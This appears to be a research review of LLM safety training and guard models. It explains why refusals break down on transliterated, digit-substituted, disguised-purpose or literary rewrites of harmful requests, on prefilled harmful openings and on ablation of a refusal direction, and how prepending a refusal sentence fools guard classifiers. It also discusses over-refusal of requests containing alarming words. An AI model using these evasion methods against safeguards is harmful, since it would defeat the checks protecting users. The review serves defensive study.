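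The evidence for the gain with role prompts is weak. Both averages for role prompts exclude the model that reasons before answering, although the averages for task prompts include it. In the table, the other four models gain an average of about 1.4 points from harmless examples, not the reported 2.0, and including the reasoning model reduces the gain to 0.1. With refusals, including that model turns the gain into a loss of 0.9. Across all four collections of requests in the study, the average effect on role prompts was slightly negative for both kinds of example. The average loss for task prompts also shrank, to 3.0 points with harmless examples and 4.0 with refusals, and results varied widely between models.

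The researchers explain the difference by arguing that safe examples reinforce a role but distract from a task. A model distributes a limited amount of attention over the text it has read. If the instruction is $L_0$ tokens long and the examples are $L_F$ tokens long, they estimate that the instruction's share shrinks roughly in proportion to $L_0/(L_0+L_F)$. But the role prompt is also an instruction at the start of the context, so the same examples should dilute it just as much. The theory also implies that the refusals, which were longer, should damage a task prompt more than the harmless examples do, but for two of the five models they damaged it less. Since the study used only one wording of each system prompt, the difference between role and task prompts could come from the wording.

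The paper's tests support a narrower lesson than its advice to pair role prompts with examples, because the models had at most 8 billion weights and the jailbreaks did not adapt to the defence or include many-shot prompts. On Qwen-7B with a task prompt, three innocent questions and answers cut the share of safe answers from 96.5% to 75.3%. An operator who adds examples to a system prompt for another purpose, such as showing how to format answers, should therefore test the model's safety again.

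## How safety training teaches refusal, and where it fails to carry over

A language model that has only learned to predict text will help with most harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), the raw version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. The chat version, which Meta had put through safety training, gave harmful answers to almost none. Safety training works on plain requests, but it works less well on some altered versions of them, partly because of how developers teach refusal.

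### Example refusals and preferences

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees harmful requests paired with refusals. For a request $x$ and a refusal $y$, training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the refusal's $t$-th token, given the request $x$ and the refusal's earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely.

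A model trained only on refusals might learn to refuse everything, so developers add harmless requests with helpful answers. The training sets in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) have two harmless requests for every harmful one. Their refusals come from a list of 20 stock sentences, such as "I can't assist with that", so that the model doesn't overfit to a single phrase. Some of the harmful requests are known jailbreaks. Training on these, called adversarial training, teaches the model to refuse a request whether it is plain or disguised, at least for disguises that developers have already collected.

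Preference training adds a worse answer for comparison. One common method, direct preference optimisation, uses a preferred answer $y^+$ (here, a refusal) and a rejected answer $y^-$ (here, harmful help), and reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

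The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of the model from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near the reference. If $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback pursues the same goal in two steps. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then generates its own answers, and training maximises

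$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones.

These methods show the model which answer is better but not why. If the developer has a written policy on, say, questions about poisons, the model has to infer the policy from the examples.

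### Training a model to reason over a policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the policy directly. It starts with a reasoning model (one that writes out a chain of thought before it answers) that OpenAI has trained to be helpful without any safety data. OpenAI puts the relevant policy in the system prompt, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer. A reward model that is also given the policy filters out poor examples.

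OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining text, so the model has to learn the policy's content to reproduce the reasoning. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores the model's answers.

OpenAI illustrates the method with a structural perturbation in which a user encoded a request for help with avoiding the police and told the model, o1, not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request, identified the trick, compared the request with the policy and refused. This is one hand-picked example, but OpenAI also reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests. It is hard to improve both by making a model more cautious. Companies have since replaced all the models in that comparison.

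*STAR-1* (2025) offers an open version of OpenAI's method. It has a policy for each of eight kinds of harm, and each policy states an objective and rules for responding. The reasoning may not need to be elaborate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which training on simple reasoning made models about as safe as training on elaborate reasoning did.

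### Abilities that generalise further than refusal

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why refusal breaks down on altered text. Most start from mismatched generalisation, an explanation from 2023. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) summarises it as safety training generalising less widely than the abilities it constrains. A model learns from a vast range of languages, spellings and codes but practises refusing on a much narrower set, so it may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. The same 2023 work described a related problem, competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe.

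Bin Safi tested the first idea on ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model received 200 harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English, in both a normal and an altered form. The altered Arabic and Hindi were written in Latin letters, as many speakers write them online, and the altered English had digits in place of some letters. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the 12,000 replies. The table leaves out unusable replies, which made up at most 5.5% of the replies for any form.

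| Form of the request | Refused | Off topic | Answered on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 93.2% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Arabic in Latin letters | 25.4% | 64.2% | 5.0% |
| Hindi | 92.5% | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 31.8% | 57.5% | 8.7% |
| English | 98.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| English with digits | 47.8% | 51.8% | 0.4% |

Refusals fell sharply, but most of the lost refusals became off-topic replies rather than harmful answers. A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in 1.0% of all replies, and in at most 4.5% for any combination of model and altered spelling. The 96-token limit could have cut some replies off before the harmful part, but a smaller test with a 256-token limit gave similar results. The judge's labels are least certain for Hindi, where it agreed less often with human annotators.

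Models can fail to refuse altered requests even when they can identify what the requests mean. Bin Safi tested this by giving models an altered request and four possible meanings, then measuring which meaning they assigned the highest probability, without letting them write a reply. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning for 78.5% of the Arabic requests in Latin letters, where guessing would give 25%, yet it refused only 5% of them. Twelve combinations of model and spelling passed a check of the test's format, and six failed. In all 12 that passed, models identified the meaning far more often than they refused or answered the request.

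The models seem to have been able to read the altered text, but not to have done so when they answered normally. Bin Safi then asked five models to rewrite each request in its normal script, and sent the result back as a new request. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, each with 50 requests. Gemma-3-4B, for example, refused 34% of the Hindi requests in Latin letters, 86% after rewriting them itself, and 100% in the normal script. This protection weakens if the model rewrites a request wrongly, so an attacker could try to cause such mistakes.

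These results support only part of the 2023 explanation. The models' ability to read did extend to more kinds of text than their refusals did, but they rarely used it to give harmful help. More capable models might do so more often. Gemma-3-27B, the largest of the ten, gave on-topic answers to 14% of the Arabic requests in Latin letters, the highest rate for that spelling, and 4% of its replies contained specific harmful content.

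### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Another explanation, from Qi and colleagues, is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the raw model start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The raw model had already learned from ordinary text that a reply that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making it more likely to begin with those words.

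The training objectives permit this shortcut. A harmful answer $h$ has a first token $h_1$ and a remainder $h_{>1}$, and its probability is

$$\pi_\theta(h\mid x)=\pi_\theta(h_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

If training makes the first factor almost zero, the whole answer becomes almost impossible, even if the second factor stays close to 1. Training on example refusals doesn't lower the second factor, because people rarely write examples that start by helping and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't either, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never generates the harmful text that would be penalized.

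Qi and colleagues then compared the probabilities that the safety-trained and base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma assigned to each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat version went on to give harmful help 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

Fine-tuning the chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers repeated the training with a penalty that limited changes to the first five tokens of its answers, the rate reached only 4.6%. This supports the idea that the model's refusals depend on those opening tokens.

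The explanation also suggests that altered text could lead to harm if its unfamiliar wording makes the usual refusal opening less likely, because the rest of the model's training may do little to prevent a harmful answer. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) gives some support for this in four small models. All four refused 100 plain harmful requests when the software always chose the most likely next token, although harmful continuations remained more probable in some models than in others. When the test applied 18 fixed rewrites to each request, the attack success rate reached 100% for three of the models.

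Qi and colleagues tried to repair the problem by training the model to change course. They took a request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$, and trained the model to produce the refusal after the harmful opening. Combined with ordinary requests $x'$ and answers $y'$, the loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\leq k})\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\right].$$

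In half of the harmful examples, $k$ was zero, which made them ordinary refusals. In the rest, $k$ was between 1 and 100. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used only 256 harmful requests.

The attack success rate with five supplied tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. On the same set of requests, the rate for an attack that searches for text to add to the prompt fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%, so the training works best against the weakness it targets. Ordinary abilities changed little, though a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8 to 49.5. Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* quotes one of the researchers, Prateek Mittal, as saying that such training is necessary but not sufficient for more robust defences.

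All of this evidence comes from models with about 7 billion weights or fewer, and the repair was tested only on Llama 2, which is now several generations old. The explanation is also harder to apply to reasoning models, because their first tokens usually belong to a chain of thought rather than a refusal. Training them to reason about safety might avoid the shortcut but leave them with other weaknesses.

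### A narrow direction in the activations

Other researchers have looked for refusal inside the model. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared a model's activations $z$ on harmful and harmless prompts and took the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[z(x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\left[z(x)\right].$$

Removing the part of models' activations that lies along a single direction made the models comply with requests they would normally refuse. If refusal depends on one narrow signal, an altered request could get through by failing to produce it.

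Bin Safi cites 2025 research finding that refusal depends on several related directions rather than one, and that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. In one 2026 experiment that Bin Safi describes, harmful and harmless requests were still easy to tell apart in the activations after being translated into less common languages, even though refusals collapsed.

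Bin Safi also tested whether refusals of altered text depend on the same direction as refusals of plain text. In three Gemma models, removing the direction for normal Arabic turned 45% to 100% of the refusals of Arabic in Latin letters into compliance. Removing a random direction had no effect. The direction from plain English mattered much less for English with digits. Removing it reversed 12 of 41 refusals by Gemma-2-9B and none of 46 by Llama-3.2-3B.

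The Llama result is weaker than it looks, because removing the direction reversed only 22% to 30% of that model's refusals in plain English. The Gemma-2-9B result is more informative, because Gemma lost all 17 of its refusals in the Arabic test. At least some refusals of altered text seem to depend on something a single direction doesn't capture.

Adjusting activations to strengthen refusal may therefore not help with altered requests if the adjustment is based on plain ones. *J-Anchor* (2026), a proposed defence against attacks that supply the start of an answer, builds separate sets of tokens for refusal and for harmfulness in each model. This fits the finding that the two are distinct.

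The explanations are compatible. A refusal signal that responds mainly to familiar requests could explain why "I cannot" is a likely opening, and its failure on unfamiliar text would then appear in the model's behaviour as mismatched generalisation.

### Changing the spelling

Altering the characters in a harmful request often makes small models less likely to comply, because they misunderstand the request. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests, each in one plain and six altered versions. The models gave harmful help on 22.9% of the plain requests. The rate was 16.9% with look-alike letters, 2.4% with digits in place of letters plus emoji, and 0.1% with an encoding. Misunderstandings rose from 0.3% on plain requests to 36.5% with digits and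 emoji and 65.6% with the encoding.

A test that recorded only whether the model gave harmful help would count these misunderstandings as improved safety. Of the 343 requests that got harmful help in plain text, 299 were misunderstood when encoded and only 34 got a safe reply. A model that understood encoded text better might also have complied with some of the other requests.

The averages also depend heavily on Mistral 7B, which produced 1,053 of the 1,232 harmful replies and complied with 91% of the plain requests. Among the other models, harmful compliance fell from about 5.8% on plain requests to about 0.7% with added emoji and 0.9% with invisible characters. The models understood both altered versions almost perfectly, so they did become safer in this case. Some of the altered versions also changed the request into a question, which may have contributed.

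*Refusal Is Not Robustness* reports a 0% success rate for plain requests to a Mistral 7B model, while Maddula reports 91%. The two tests used different requests and possibly different versions of Mistral. The large gap shows that a single success rate means little without its test conditions.

An AI judge labelled most of the replies in Maddula's study, and a human reviewer agreed with 93% of the labels in a random sample of 100. The study didn't include harmless requests for comparison, so it can't distinguish a general difficulty reading altered text from an effect specific to harmful text. Its alterations are also heavier than ordinary typos. Neither Maddula nor Bin Safi measured how a few misspellings such as "libary" affect refusal.

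### Disguising the purpose

Larger models read altered spelling much better than smaller ones, and those tested in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) still refused harmful requests written that way. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju ran 3,312 tests, based on 81 harmful requests, on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored a full refusal as 0, a partial leak as one third, most of the requested information as two thirds, and full compliance as 1. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

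| Form of the request | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.4% | 7.4% | 21.4% |
| Look-alike characters | 6.6% | 5.3% | 14.8% |
| Splitting | 7.0% | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| Indirect wording | 16.5% | 15.2% | 34.2% |
| Disguised purpose | 62% | 45% | 72% |

Look-alike characters and splitting did slightly worse than plain requests for every model. For GPT-5, look-alike characters lowered the total by just two steps on the four-level scale across 81 answers. Even so, nothing suggests that these alterations helped. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju found replies in which a model pointed out the attempted trick before refusing, so obvious tampering may have been a warning sign.

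Giving the request an apparently legitimate purpose had a much larger effect, but its size depends on the scoring. The rate of full compliance rose from 2% to 7% for GPT-5, from 2% to 3% for Claude, and from 11% to 33% for Gemini. Most of the increase in the weighted scores therefore came from partial answers. Some of these may have been reasonable replies to the question as the user put it, because the judge was given the general category of harm instead of the original request. Full compliance reached 24% to 61% when the researchers also changed the requested form of the answer, so the weighting doesn't fully explain the weakness.

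Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies and was also one of the models under test, so the comparison between Claude and its competitors deserves some caution, even though the judge agreed with manual labels on 91% of 100 replies. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju attribute some failures to input defences and others to output defences. But they couldn't see inside the systems, so their results show which requests succeeded more clearly than which defence failed.

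Newer models showed a similar weakness on a larger benchmark. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests in literary and scholarly styles and tested 31 models from 11 companies. The benchmark has 7,047 items. The attack success rate was 3.84% for plain requests and 55.75% after rewriting, according to the abstract and summary table, though the results text gives the second figure as 55.14%.

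The judging may have widened the gap. Three open models, all among those being tested, voted on whether each reply was safe. They were instructed to choose "unsafe" when uncertain, and a long interpretation of a strange text is harder to judge than a short refusal of a plain request. The judges saw only the reply, and their instructions didn't require a successful answer to be as useful as one from a model without safeguards. The 55.75% is therefore a poor estimate of how often someone would get practical help.

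An increase of more than 50 points is still hard to explain through judging alone, especially since success rates on rewritten requests ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash under the same judges. The tests used the companies' public interfaces, so guards could have blocked some replies. That might explain why Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.0% on weapons of mass destruction. Newer models may also do better, as GPT-6 Astra's results on biology jailbreaks suggest.

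If models rely partly on alarming words, they should also refuse harmless requests that contain them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found this in 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defense competition. Models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of requests without them. The paper describes the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but if some of the requests with alarming words were riskier, wording would explain less of the difference. Either way, training models to refuse requests with those words more often would increase over-refusal without stopping harmful requests that avoid them.

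### Does reasoning first help?

Reasoning should help most when the request is hard to decipher. The o1 example and Bin Safi's rewriting test both fit this. In each, once the model had worked out what the text meant, it could apply what it had learned about refusing. Reasoning should help less when the request disguises its purpose, because a model can understand every word and still accept the stated reason for asking.

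Long reasoning can even make models less safe. Galisai and colleagues cite studies in which complex analytical tasks shifted models from refusing towards completing the task. In their own results, DeepSeek R1, which is trained to reason before answering, gave harmful replies to 72.6% of the rewritten requests. This doesn't show that reasoning caused the failures, because the benchmark didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning. The test of safe examples described earlier did make that comparison for Qwen3-8B, and adding examples to its system prompt usually reduced safety more when the model reasoned first.

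Much may depend on what the model learned to reason about. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used reasoning from seven teacher models to train six student models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. A bigger or safer teacher didn't always produce a safer student. Some students also lost a great deal of ability. Qwen2.5-14B's performance fell by 48% to 57% after it learned from a teacher with 1.5 billion weights.

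The students still gave unsafe answers, often after reasoning much like their teacher's. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Many of the requests that got an unsafe answer on the first try got a safe one more than half the time. The students had evidently learned to refuse these requests, but not reliably. This helps an attacker who can ask repeatedly, since one unsafe answer may be enough.

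Pathmanathan and Huang traced the student model's unsafe answers to the original model, as it was before safety training. The student's activations on these answers were more similar to the original's, so the researchers generated eight answers and kept the one whose activations were least similar to the original's. This reduced attack success by an average of 28.2% to 35.4% across three sets of jailbreaks, and the reduction persisted after reinforcement learning.

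The paper calls the loss of ordinary ability minimal, but its table shows average drops of 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge. The same guard model filtered the training examples, supplied the reward during reinforcement learning and judged the final answers, so any consistent mistakes it makes could have shaped the student models and gone unnoticed in the test.

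## How a guard model reaches its verdict

Many of the experiments on safety training used a guard model to score the answers, so a guard's mistakes can distort research as well as let harmful text through. Most open guard models are fine-tuned language models. Many later ones follow the pattern of Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023.

### From text to a score

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, describe a guard $G$ as a function of a set of safety policies $S$ and a text $x$:

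$$y = G(S, x), \qquad y \in \{\text{safe}, \text{unsafe}\}.$$

The text to be checked is a user's prompt, either alone or with the model's answer. Software combines the policies and this text into one input. For a Llama Guard-style model, the input usually contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation with each speaker labelled, and an instruction to give a verdict. The instruction varies between guards. According to the template in *Conf-Guard* (2026), WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, has to answer three questions at once: whether the request is harmful, whether the model's answer is a refusal, and whether that answer is harmful.

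Like any language model, the guard then computes a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a more likely token. Only two logits matter here, $z_u$ for "unsafe" and $z_s$ for "safe", and the score is

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_u-z_s)}}.$$

The system flags the text if this score reaches the threshold. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the guard computes $z_u = 2.4$ and $z_s = 1.2$. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, so it is $1/(1+e^{-(2.4-1.2)})$, or about 0.77. The system would flag the question at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. If a new wording lowered $z_u$ by 1.3, the score would drop to about 0.48 and the question would pass at either threshold.

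Some guards choose the label with the larger logit, which is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes one such guard. Harmful text is far more common in a guard's training data than in ordinary traffic, so a score of 0.77 doesn't mean that 77% of similar requests are harmful, and an operator should set the threshold using real conversations.

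The choice of labels can matter as much as the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as either safe or unsafe. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 systems, found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard flagged 94.9% of harmful requests when "controversial" counted as unsafe and 82.3% when it didn't.

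A guard that writes its verdict as ordinary text can also fail by answering the user's request instead of classifying it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guards and found this failure in two of them. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the request in 13.6% of its responses, and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. Software that only compares the two logits avoids this problem because its only possible result is a verdict.

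### Small classifiers and larger guards

The guards that need the least computing power are encoders, which are small models that read the whole text at once and output a score directly. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, and the larger one took about 0.03 seconds per prompt in the test by Waibl and colleagues. Developers often train encoders to recognise jailbreaks or prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions) rather than harmful subjects.

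The results reflect this difference in purpose. Fomin (2026) found in *When Benchmarks Lie* that Prompt Guard 2 flagged 36.7% of plain harmful requests and 48.5% of jailbreaks, while Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of the plain requests and 28.9% of the jailbreaks. Of two other encoders, one flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but none of the plain harmful requests, and the other flagged 99.8% of attacks but also 82.4% of harmless prompts.

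Fine-tuned language models are larger, usually with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters. They cost more to run but have broader knowledge of language and can take written policies as input. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 can also act as guards when instructed to classify a prompt. In jailbreak tests by Waibl and colleagues, these models flagged a median of 14.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while specialised jailbreak detectors flagged 50.4%. The researchers conclude that the specialised detectors respond more to the form of an attack than to its intent.

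### Policies supplied at run time

A guard with fixed categories can miss harm that falls outside them. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a request from someone who wants to live secretly in an abandoned ski lodge. Google's ShieldGemma-9B classified it as safe, and its four training categories didn't include planning a crime.

Newer guards let the operator supply the policy with each request, so the operator can add a rule about copyright, for example, without retraining the guard. *TRACE* (2026) lists two such guards, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard.

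Zheng and colleagues measured how much supplying a list of categories helps their own guard, RSafe. They used F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts that the guard flags; 1 is a perfect score. On a collection of prompts that RSafe had not trained on, supplying the collection's own list raised F1 from 0.845 to 0.899 for plain prompts and from 0.668 to 0.717 for adversarial ones. This is close to a best case, because an operator rarely has a list that matches incoming attacks so well.

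Longer instructions don't always make a guard more accurate. Waibl and colleagues tested three instructions on general-purpose models acting as guards. GPT-5.2 classified 93.9% of prompts correctly with a one-line instruction, 86.1% with a longer one, and 89.8% when the longer one also listed the categories of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 74.5% with the one-line instruction to 84.5% with either longer one. An operator who changes a policy's wording should therefore measure both error rates again.

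### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a label. GuardReasoner learned to do this from a training set called GR-Train, which contains worked reasoning. RSafe uses reinforcement learning instead. It starts from Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, and makes several attempts at each of about 10,000 training examples. Attempt $i$ earns the reward

$$\rho_i = \alpha f_i + (1-\alpha)c_i,$$

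where $f_i$ is 1 if the attempt has the required format (reasoning, then a verdict) and $c_i$ is 1 if the verdict also matches the label. Training then compares each attempt with the average of its group of $M$ attempts:

$$A_i = \rho_i - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_j.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and there are three attempts. One is correct, one has the right format but the wrong verdict, and one has the wrong format. Their rewards are 1, 0.2 and 0, so their advantages $A_i$ are 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4. Training makes the correct attempt more likely and the other two less likely. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a guard can get the full reward for poor reasoning that ends in the right verdict.

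The benefit of reasoning varied between tests. On XSTest, a set of answers to requests that are harmful or only sound harmful, RSafe's F1 was 0.816, against 0.474 for a version without reasoning. On OpenAI's moderation test, the version without reasoning did slightly better, at 0.780 against 0.764. RSafe beat GuardReasoner-8B on four of six test collections. However, Llama Guard 3, which does not use reasoning, beat both models on XSTest and OpenAI's moderation test. RSafe was also trained on examples from all six collections, which probably helped it.

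Another reasoning guard, ARBITER, flagged 96.15% of the jailbreaks in the WildJailbreak collection, according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). ARBITER was trained on WildGuardMix, and the Allen Institute for AI produced both collections, so the test prompts may have resembled the training prompts. Reasoning also takes time, because the guard generates many tokens instead of one.

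### The leading open guards in late 2026

Oblakov and colleagues compared 35 open guards in September 2026 and ranked them by the geometric mean of their scores on 19 groups of tests. YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B came first with 0.764, followed by SingGuard-2B with 0.755 and the researchers' own HiveTraceGuard-Pro with 0.743. The table shows some of the English results for these and four other well-known guards. ToxicChat consists of messages people sent to a chatbot, and Aegis 2.0 is a general safety collection.

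| Guard | Parameters | Aegis 2.0 prompts (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) | Prompt injections flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 8 billion | 0.85 | 0.55 | 90% | 72 ms |
| SingGuard-2B | 2 billion | 0.84 | 0.54 | 76% | 53 ms |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 0.82 | 0.51 | 88% | 14 ms |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 3 billion | 0.85 | 0.61 | 74% | 15 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8 billion | 0.86 | 0.58 | 83% | 153 ms |
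| Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety | 4 billion | 0.86 | 0.49 | 83% | 55 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 0.71 | 0.26 | 66% | 86 ms |

The ranking depends heavily on the choice of tests. Three of the 19 test groups are the researchers' own, and without them HiveTraceGuard-Pro drops from third to fifth. Seven groups contain only attacks, which favours guards that flag many inputs. HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 26.8% of harmless items across the suite, which would be far too many for a public chat system.

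Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B came only sixth in that ranking, but it did best among the specialised guards that Waibl and colleagues tested on plain harmful requests. It flagged 94.9% of them and none of 300 harmless ones. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B flagged 93.1% of the harmful requests and PolyGuard-Qwen 92.9%. The test left out YuFeng-XGuard and SingGuard, so it doesn't show which guard is best. Llama Guard 4 was well behind the leaders in both studies, despite its size.

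### Where the labels come from

A guard learns what "unsafe" means from labelled examples. Developers collect these from public datasets, from people who write harmful requests for the purpose, and increasingly from other language models. The security company Sangfor trained a guard for its customers on about 200,000 records, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026). Sangfor's staff produced most of the records, and the rest came from public collections. Within three months of deployment, monitoring had found that the guard missed three unfamiliar ways of writing a request and three unfamiliar kinds of harm.

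Public datasets also differ in what they label. One may mark rude messages, while another may mark requests that a model should refuse. Researchers often merge these into a single label. For its tests, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts as unsafe anything that a dataset calls harmful, toxic, against policy or in need of a refusal. A guard trained on labels merged this way would have to learn several ideas as one.

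The bigger danger is that a guard learns a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes a text harmful. For example, if most training prompts about drugs are harmful, a guard can score well by flagging any mention of drugs. Oblakov and colleagues try to prevent this by pairing harmful examples with harmless ones from the same field, such as pharmacology. Probes can learn shortcuts too. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues found that probes meant to detect harmful requests had instead learned trigger words and patterns of instruction.

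A guard model's verdict can be affected by traces of the language model that wrote the text. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model flagged about 97% of harmful prompts, suspiciously more than any competitor. Another Mistral model had written some of those prompts. After Waibl and colleagues had a different model paraphrase them, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

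### When refusal wording looks safe

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traced one shortcut, treating a refusal as a sign of safety, from the training data to the guards' mistakes. Developers often get harmless answers by giving harmful requests to a model that refuses them, and harmful answers from a model without safety training. As a result, refusals and harmful content almost never appear together in the training data. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

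A guard trained on this data could learn that refusal wording means an answer is safe. But an answer can begin with an apology and still give dangerous instructions. To test whether guards make this mistake, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful answers and added a standard refusal sentence to each without changing anything else. They tried three refusal sentences and, for comparison, three sentences that weren't refusals. The table shows how often at least one of the three sentences, placed at the start of the answer, changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

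| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentence | Other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis 2.0 with reasoning | 4.93% | 3.55% |

These percentages are shares of all 282 answers, including those the guard had already missed. WildGuard caught only 67.4% of the unmodified answers, so a refusal sentence made it miss more than half of the answers it had caught.

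Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 extra safe answers, a mix of outright refusals, explanations of the danger, offers of other help and changes of subject. Guards trained on it barely reacted to refusal wording, which suggests that more varied safe answers weaken the shortcut. The guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the data caused this. Reasoning alone was not enough, since both GuardReasoner models were vulnerable.

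Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers haven't published the training data, also showed the shortcut. The rate for Llama Guard 3 was 18.1% at 1 billion parameters and 6.4% at 8 billion. The rate for Qwen3Guard was 8.9% at 0.6 billion parameters and 6.0% at 8 billion. Smaller versions, which operators often choose for speed, were generally more vulnerable.

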